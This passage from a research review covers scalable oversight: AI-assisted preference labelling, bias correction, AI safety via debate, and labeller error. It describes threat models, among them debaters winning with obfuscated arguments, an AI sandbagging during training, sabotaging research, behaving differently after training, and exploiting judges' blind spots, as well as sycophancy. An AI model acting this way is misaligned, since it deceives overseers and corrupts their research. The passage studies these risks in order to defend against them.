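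The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques written by AI. On harder maths questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time. They were right 69% of the time when they saw two of the larger model's answers, and 70% when they also saw two critiques of those answers. Accuracy fell to 66% when they were given critiques of the critiques as well. There was a similar drop with a smaller model's work, in both maths and English. Each drop was only one to three questions out of 64, so it may be due to chance, but accuracy had at least stopped rising.

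Wen, Lou and colleagues did not train the models on these judgments, so their study tests only the grading half of recursive reward modelling. McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, but they described it as only the first step and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile.

### AI labels that people check

AI can also supply most of the labels, while people write the rules or check a sample. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. A language model reads two answers and one of these principles, and its choice becomes the label. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness.

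People can read the principles and change a bad one. But a principle that favours honesty won't help a model recognise a false claim if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. And when one model labels every pair, its biases can cause the same errors throughout the data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in AI judges: favouring longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. Using several AI judges helps less if they make the same mistakes.

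*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined AI labels with careful human ones. Its developers started with a small set of pairs labelled by people, who could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. They then repeated these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on AI labels and test it on the human labels.
2. Look for new pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction leads to eight new pairs, a correct one made with 60% confidence to four, and a correct one made with 90% confidence to one.
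3. Have several language models vote on the new pairs, after showing them similar pairs with human labels.

This produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then sorted through tens of millions more without further human labelling. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

In the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Filtering by people raised the score by 2.3 points. The developers suggest that their AI judges may not have been capable enough, so stronger ones might add more.

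A separate test varied how much help the human labellers had:

| What labellers could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written guidelines for each pair as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Search engines and AI assistants as well | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered different pairs, and the developers had found that this alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. So the gain from unaided labelling may be noise, but the gain from labelling with every tool is too large to be noise. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with AI help produce better training data for a reward model, though it doesn't separate the effect of the AI assistants from that of the search engines.

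The process also identified labels that were probably wrong. When the developers reversed the labels on pairs they had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Xia and colleagues developed a way to correct AI labels without checking them all. People label a small sample that the AI has labelled too, and the difference shows how biased the AI is. In its basic form, the calculation is

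corrected loss = average loss on all the AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the sample

The method also adjusts for differences between the sample and the rest of the data.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and chooses the long answer 70% of the time. People label 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the AI chooses the long answer 72% of the time and people choose it 56% of the time, so the AI's bias toward long answers is 16 points. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected rate of 54%. If the reward model can use only length, the extra reward it gives long answers falls from 0.85 to 0.16.

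The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 56%, but that estimate depends more on which pairs are in the sample. When the AI usually agrees with people, the difference between their labels varies less than the labels themselves. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, 500 human labels are roughly equivalent to 5,000 if the AI disagrees with people 10% of the time, and to 1,250 if it disagrees 40% of the time.

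To test the method, the researchers flipped 40% of the human labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. They trained policies directly on the comparisons and measured how often another AI preferred the policy's output to a reference answer. The table shows the results for the less random of two settings.

| Labels used in training | Summaries | Dialogue |
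|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels without correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels with correction | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| Human labels only | 80.4% | 68.0% |

In the more random setting, the corrected policies scored 1.8 points higher on summaries and 0.2 points higher on dialogue than those trained only on human labels. Random flips are easier to handle than real bias, so the researchers ran a more realistic dialogue test, in which a small language model supplied the labels and a larger one stood in for the human. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, while training on the larger model's labels alone gave 83.7%.

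The method treats every disagreement as the AI's mistake, because its target is what people prefer. If the AI judge in the example of 1,000 comparisons overrated long answers but was less easily misled than people by a confident style, the method would count both kinds of disagreement as the AI's mistakes.

| Comparisons | AI labels right | Human labels right | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
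| 700 ordinary | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 ordinary, where the wrong answer is longer | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 misleading | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Limit for a reward model that learns the majority view | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The correction fixes the 100 comparisons where the AI favours length. But it also makes the majority label wrong on the 200 misleading comparisons, where the AI was usually right, so the accuracy limit falls from 90% to 80%. A perfect correction only reproduces what people would have chosen, however many AI labels the developer adds.

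Better help for the people labelling the sample would raise the target. If critiques and other tools raised their accuracy on the misleading comparisons from 30% to 60%, the same correction would let a reward model get all 1,000 right. Since the sample contains only a few hundred pairs, a developer could have an expert spend an hour on each one, using every available tool.

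## The view that two AIs should argue before a judge

When an AI critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, nobody is assigned to rebut the claim. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing such mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions so hard that people may not be able to judge an answer even after seeing an explanation.

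### The game and its central claim

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Two AIs, which researchers usually call Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
5. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

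In the paper's example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply likely to change the judge's mind. The judge reads only the line of argument that the AIs chose, not a full comparison. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

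The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater can win by exposing just one flaw in the other side's case. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike a lawyer, neither has to defend an assigned side, and either may argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as something to test for each kind of question.

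### Narrowing 1,024 steps to one

Suppose Alice reports the closing balance of an account after 1,024 transactions, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the ledger. For long calculations like this, Irving and colleagues proposed halving the dispute repeatedly. Alice states the balance after transaction 512, and Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then states the balance at the middle of that half, and so on until one transaction is left.

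Suppose Alice counted transaction 700 as a deposit of $900 when it was $90, so every later balance is $810 too high.

| Round | Alice states the balance after transaction | Correct? | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5–9 | 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 | Only 700 is wrong | 699–700 |
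| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The judge looks up transaction 700, sees $90 and rules for Bob. Apart from the ten balances, the judge has read only one of the 1,024 transactions. A ledger with about a million transactions would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still read only one transaction.

Alice can't hide the error by misstating an intermediate balance. The opening balance is right and the closing balance is wrong, so whatever middle balance she gives, one half must start with a correct balance and end with a wrong one. If the closing balance had been right, an honest Alice could have defended every step.

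### The comparison with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how hard a problem a judge could settle this way. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows like a fixed power of its size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For n = 50, n³ is 125,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about a million billion. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a completed sudoku.

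| Set-up | What the judge decides | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | Whether the claim is true | P |
| One AI offers a solution | Whether the solution passes a check | NP |
| Alice offers a solution and Bob objects | Whether the solution survives the objection | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for many rounds | Who is right at the end | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, some fast judge will reach the right answer when both sides debate as well as possible.

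By the same analogy, a model trained only on answers that the judge can work out alone can improve on its training data only by removing random errors. Debate could in principle do more, since the judge only has to be right about the end of the argument. But the theorem assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and that the judge always applies the rule correctly. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

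### Errors that neither side can find

In the ledger example, Bob has to know the correct balance at every midpoint. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater lacks that kind of knowledge. They had people debate physics problems before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

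Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If Alice keeps splitting the ranges, Bob can only guess which one contains a factor.

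Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

A false claim can be split into two statements, "A is true" and "if A is true, the claim is true." Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each statement again in a slightly different way gives four statements, and still exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

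The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look just like dishonest ones. A true conclusion may depend on hundreds of steps that must all be correct, and a dishonest opponent can claim there must be a mistake somewhere. In some honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would be likely to expose a flaw. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument. Long experience may justify an expert's trust in a conclusion even if the expert can't break that experience down into steps a layperson can check.

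### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through the steps and points to one he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest side's work and the judge's work stay manageable.

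For an argument of T steps, the honest side's work provably grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

A second version allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a flaw in its method. Alice must also predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters decide whether they see the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

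This version guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of debates. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates raises that to about 98%. The proof requires that small errors don't add up to a large one. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than K points, where K is a constant. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. When K is 1, the published formula calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed answer, though its constants are meant for the proof rather than as a practical recommendation.

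The theorem uses the judge's answers as the standard of correctness and assumes that the AIs can predict them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

The method also loses much of what made debate attractive. To defend a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Some problems may have no reasonably short explanation that people can check.

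### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates but no longer require Bob to find the mistake. Alice is the prover, who breaks the argument into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
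2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains points if the new estimates contradict Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. At the end, human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

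Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while saying that exactly one is false. Alice will probably choose a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice uses the same trick again, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice gains little from this confusion because the reward depends on the size of Bob's error.

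An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

Suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 2% chance of being wrong |
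|---|---|---|---|
| 40 studies support the drug | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 31 studies support the drug | 1 | 31 | 62% |
| A proof with 60 essential steps | 1 | 60 | 100% |

If Alice has an argument with a small ρ and knows the answers to its subclaims, then honest play earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. The other half of the theorem says that for any strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's ensures that

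Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small margin.

With ρ = 4 and d = 2, Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016, by playing honestly. If Alice is right half the time, the reward is at most 0.008 plus the margin. Alice must therefore be right almost every time to earn the full honest reward.

If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, so the researchers suggest having a computer check those and using debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

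Bob's extra computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

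### Checking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed some of these limits. In its protocol, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A person judges the last subclaim.

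Suppose Alice falsely claims that 40 of 60 studies support the drug, when most of the 60 don't. She must have misreported at least 10 of the 40, so a random pick finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ in each round, the chance of ending on one after d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. For three rounds with ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so running the debate 191 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching the lie. If every claim split into 60 subclaims, the full argument would end in 216,000 subclaims, and the judge would see at most 191 of them.

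Bob now only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. Playing honestly is the best strategy for either AI, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgments if verdicts are the only information it gets from people. A protocol that used substantially fewer would have to draw on some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts. Like the earlier proofs, this one assumes those verdicts are correct.

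### How a verdict becomes a reward

In training, the winning AI receives a positive reward and the loser an equal negative one, such as 1 and −1. With those values, an honest AI that wins a share w of debates has an average reward of 2w − 1, which is 0.2 if judges side with it 60% of the time. That signal is weak, but over many debates it favours honest arguments.

But suppose the false answer wins 70% of debates on one kind of question. Arguing for the true answer then earns an average of −0.4 on those questions, and training teaches the AI to give the false answer, even if judges do well on all other questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

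People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a reward model on human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. They expected the reward model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Such a reward model could be more accurate than people who judge answers without a debate, because it learns from people who have heard both sides. It would also learn any mistakes that judges still share after a debate.

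Wrongly accepting an answer may do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

### What a safety case needs besides a good judge

Even a very accurate judge would not be enough to show that a trained AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper is for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The AI would work in an isolated data centre for perhaps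 12 hours at a time, doing one or two weeks' worth of human work, and send back a research paper.

| What the developer must show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate well | The AI avoids some winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them |
| An AI that debates well gives correct answers nearly all the time | Obfuscated arguments succeed, or judges make systematic errors |
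| The AI stays honest in use | It behaves differently once training is over |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | A few well-chosen errors add up to serious harm |

Only one of these claims depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out an AI that deliberately avoids good arguments during training. One idea is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls. To keep the AI honest in use, the developer would keep running debates about its work and train on the results. The developer would reject the finished paper if it failed any one of several debates.

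The claim about correct answers requires that neither the human judges nor the model that imitates them make large systematic errors. The model matters because it will judge most debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

They also worry that a debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, which a person who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Some protocols deal with this through cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen how the debate continued. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the related problem that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

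Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case along these lines today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to how AI researchers use safety cases. In established safety-critical industries, safety cases guide work on hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI alignment researchers mostly use them to justify a system that already exists.

### What the proofs assume about people

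Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the result would be safe if people judged the end of every branch of the argument. The second is whether training on short debates leads to the same result. Systematic human bias can make the result unsafe even when every branch is judged, and a perfect debate protocol would then reach that same unsafe result faster.

Random errors are manageable. Suppose judges get 1% of final subclaims wrong at random. Over the 191 debates needed to catch a liar in the example above, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one. If three people judged each final subclaim and the majority decided, that chance would fall to about 6%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that asking enough people deals with random errors, but the method must also withstand systematic ones.

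Suppose that judges of the 1,024-transaction ledger approve false amounts in foreign-currency entries but in no others, and that about ten entries, or 1%, are in a foreign currency. An Alice that falsifies an entry at random wins about 1% of debates. An Alice that has learned the pattern falsifies a foreign-currency entry and wins every time, even though Bob points to the right transaction. Rewarding Alice for winning debates could be enough to teach it the pattern. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge, but this works only if somebody has identified those kinds.

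People do have biases of this kind, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that they can cause systematic errors when people evaluate the work of more capable AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges improved from 41% to 58% accuracy after reading a debate, but they were still wrong about two times in five. Debate works only if people rarely misjudge the last step and debaters can't predict their mistakes. That depends on the people judging, so no proof about the rules of the game can establish it.

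## How much labelling error is random and how much is shared

All sides agree that labellers make many mistakes, but disagree about how many a reward model can average away. If nearly all the errors are random, reward models can already become much more accurate than a single labeller, and large numbers of cheap labels may be enough. If labellers share many of their errors, more labels of the same kind won't help, and the missing knowledge has to come from experts, AI critics or the model's own pretraining. Nobody seems to have measured the split directly in a large preference dataset. Researchers have instead added random errors to labels to see how much harm they do, and have separately looked for mistakes that many labellers make.

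### Flipping labels at random

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 161,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. Before training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of the pairs.

The table's second column shows how much accuracy a small reward model lost on test pairs with the original labels. The other two columns come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a pair on which 84% of labellers choose the same answer.

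| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Labels still favouring that answer | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 77% | 1.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 70% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 64% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% | 0 |

The favoured answer's lead shrinks as soon as labels are swapped, but accuracy falls slowly because that answer stays ahead until half of them are swapped. In the formula, the lead halves when 21% of labels are swapped. Wu found that the average lead halved at 16% in the small model, with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in a model with 2 billion.

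Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the model's picks have changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model changed its pick on 11% of test pairs. About 6% went from matching the label to missing it and about 5% went the other way, so accuracy hardly changed.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found similar tolerance in four datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. A model that scored 70% on clean labels and kept 79% of that would score 55%, only slightly better than the 50% it would get by guessing. As the formula predicts, adding noise moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50% but did not reverse them.

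Sun and colleagues made their simulated labellers more realistic by having them err more often when two answers had similar true scores. The true scores came from an existing reward model. Overall error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. Standard Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, models that learned to classify each answer separately as a winner or a loser did better.

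Reward models can learn something even when most of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy was 80% when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals and 72% when they replaced three quarters. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when every label was random.

### Why these tests can't rule out shared errors

Random flips affect every kind of comparison equally, while shared errors fall on particular kinds, such as the 200 misleading comparisons in the earlier example. A reward model can learn these shared errors as a rule.

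The simulated labellers in Sun and colleagues' experiment could not make shared errors. The simulation gave each labeller at least a 50% chance of being right on every pair, so the majority could be wrong only by chance.

Wu used real human labels, as did Shen and colleagues for some of their datasets. Both also tested their models on labels from the same source, so a reward model that repeats a shared mistake still counts as accurate. A reward model can still learn a shared mistake after the random flips. If 70% of labellers prefer an answer with an invented fact, 58% of the labels still favour it after 30% are flipped.

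One of Wu's experiments came closer to testing errors that follow a pattern. Wu again swapped the labels on 30% of pairs, but chose either the pairs with the largest difference in reward or those with the smallest. Swapping the labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, and the small model changed its pick on 23% of test pairs. Swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the model changed its pick on 40%. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. Real labellers do make more mistakes on close pairs, but they get some of them right, whereas the simulated labellers here got them all wrong.

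### Choices that labellers barely hold

Wu also ran a choice blindness experiment on labellers. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

One person chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the rejected reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate. People defended the substituted reply in this way in 21% of swaps. In another 35%, they gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have remembered their judgment without noticing the swap.

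The experiment shows that people hold many of these preferences weakly. It doesn't show that labellers make the same mistakes, since Wu introduced the swaps. Weak preferences should produce mostly random error unless something pushes everyone in the same direction. The participants matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If errors were independent and all pairs equally hard, that rate would mean each person was right about 67% of the time, so random error could be common. The experiment is less encouraging for methods that ask labellers to give reasons, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

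In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people also contradict themselves when nobody tricks them. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two near-identical requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

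Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions like these are more likely in one direction than the other, so they wouldn't average out. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The half of raters who varied less by this measure gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half.

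*PluriHarms* (2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of its 150 prompts, but its appendix suggests the figure is about 11%. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure appears to add the two counts together.

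Without gold labels, the study also can't show which group of raters makes more mistakes, only that the two groups lean in different directions. Consistency doesn't show this either, because someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a high score will look more consistent than someone who separates requests for prevention advice from requests for methods.

### Tastes that labellers share

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which included a separate check on the labels, provides stronger evidence of shared error. The researchers had language models write answers in either a confident or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

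Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in confident answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. This bias remained after the researchers combined several crowdworkers' verdicts on each answer. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own labels are an imperfect standard.

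When other crowdworkers rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals to answer did. Ratings of how confident an answer sounded had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of its quality, but some of that correlation may not be labelling error, because good answers may also sound confident.

Labellers may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a convincing answer that repeated the user's mistake over a correct one.

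A later study by Meta researchers, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that this preference depends heavily on the data. The researchers used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than lost.

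| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the middle column gives little cause for concern. A preference for agreement is most likely to be an error in the last column. There, this preference is large in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers to their own questions. It is small in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. A developer who looked only at the overall figures would think the first two datasets had much the same problem.

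The last column suggests that shared errors depend on who the labellers are and what developers ask them to do. It still doesn't measure the error rate, because an answer that challenges the user may lose for another reason, such as rudeness.

A reward model's preference for long answers is harder to trace to labellers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels, which could reflect a bias or could arise because longer replies are often more useful. Wu then swapped half the labels at random, which left no information in them about length or anything else. The model trained on these labels still tended to rank replies by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of the bias blamed on labellers may therefore come from the model or the training process.

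### When labellers want different things

People can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, a reward model that ranks the two answers the same way for everyone can match a randomly chosen person's preference at most 60% of the time. That limit depends on who is in the group.

Ordinary preference data can't show whether labellers disagree because of error or because of differences in taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for datasets that record one anonymous choice at a time. An even split looks the same in such data whether everyone is unsure and picks at random, two equal groups hold firm and opposite views, or nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice.

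Asking the same people twice would separate the first two cases. Saravanan and colleagues describe each person by a number from −1 (always picks B) to +1 (always picks A), and call the variance of this number across people τ. They show that

τ / 2 = chance that two people disagree − chance that one person disagrees with themselves

Suppose two people disagree half the time. If each person also changes their answer half the time when asked again, τ is 0 and all the disagreement is random. If each changes their answer only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8 and most of the disagreement is lasting. The formula assumes that people don't just remember their first answer. Letting people say they have no preference identifies the third case.

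Lasting disagreement between labellers may still involve error, as when one always trusts confident answers and another always checks them. If all labellers make the same mistake every time, they agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, so the data look perfect.

Errors are especially hard to distinguish from differences in values when people rate harm. In *PluriHarms*, each of 100 people rated every prompt, and the ratings depended partly on their education and their experience of toxic content. A developer who removes the outliers may remove people with different values rather than careless raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduced a statistical method that tries to filter out individual mistakes while keeping disagreements between groups.

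With few labels per item, even the size of the limit is uncertain. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a dataset in which about three people labelled the emotion in each text. Estimates of the share of a model's errors due to unavoidable disagreement ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% is impossible, which shows that three labels per text are too few for a reliable estimate. Inoshita concluded only that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable.

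### What would settle the question

The most direct test of how much error is shared would be to collect many independent labels on each comparison and check the majority against gold labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows why two labels aren't enough. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

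Random error could produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that crowdworkers share mistakes. Suppose four people each judge two-way choices correctly 82% of the time and err independently. If they are split into two pairs, the pairs would pick opposite winners on about 9% of the items where both members of each pair agree. With two groups of five, all agreeing within their group, the figure would fall to about 0.1%. If it stayed near 9% instead, that would point to a real difference between the groups, and gold labels could then show which group was wrong.

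Existing datasets each lack something needed to separate random error from shared error. *PluriHarms* has 100 ratings per prompt but no gold labels. Hosking and colleagues had careful labels for comparison, but only for a few hundred answers. Jha rejected two other well-known datasets, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it didn't identify the annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that researchers can rarely see how long labellers had been working or what they had just read, so they can't test whether working conditions cause shared errors.

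A study to separate random from shared error could be fairly small. If 70% of labellers make the same mistake on a comparison, most of a sample of 15 labels would be wrong about 95% of the time, compared with 78% for a sample of three. At 15 labels each, 1,000 comparisons would need 15,000 labels, the same number as in *PluriHarms*. Some labellers should judge the same items again weeks later, and all of them should be able to say they have no preference.

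Researchers would then need to break the results down by type of comparison. A majority that is wrong on 5% of comparisons overall might be wrong on 1% of everyday requests and 40% of confident answers to technical questions, and only the second group would need experts. Gold labels are hardest to get for those technical questions, because experts may share mistakes too. Researchers could use planted errors there, since they know the right answer in advance, but people may find these easier or harder to spot than errors AI systems make on their own.

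## Does AI help make judges more accurate?

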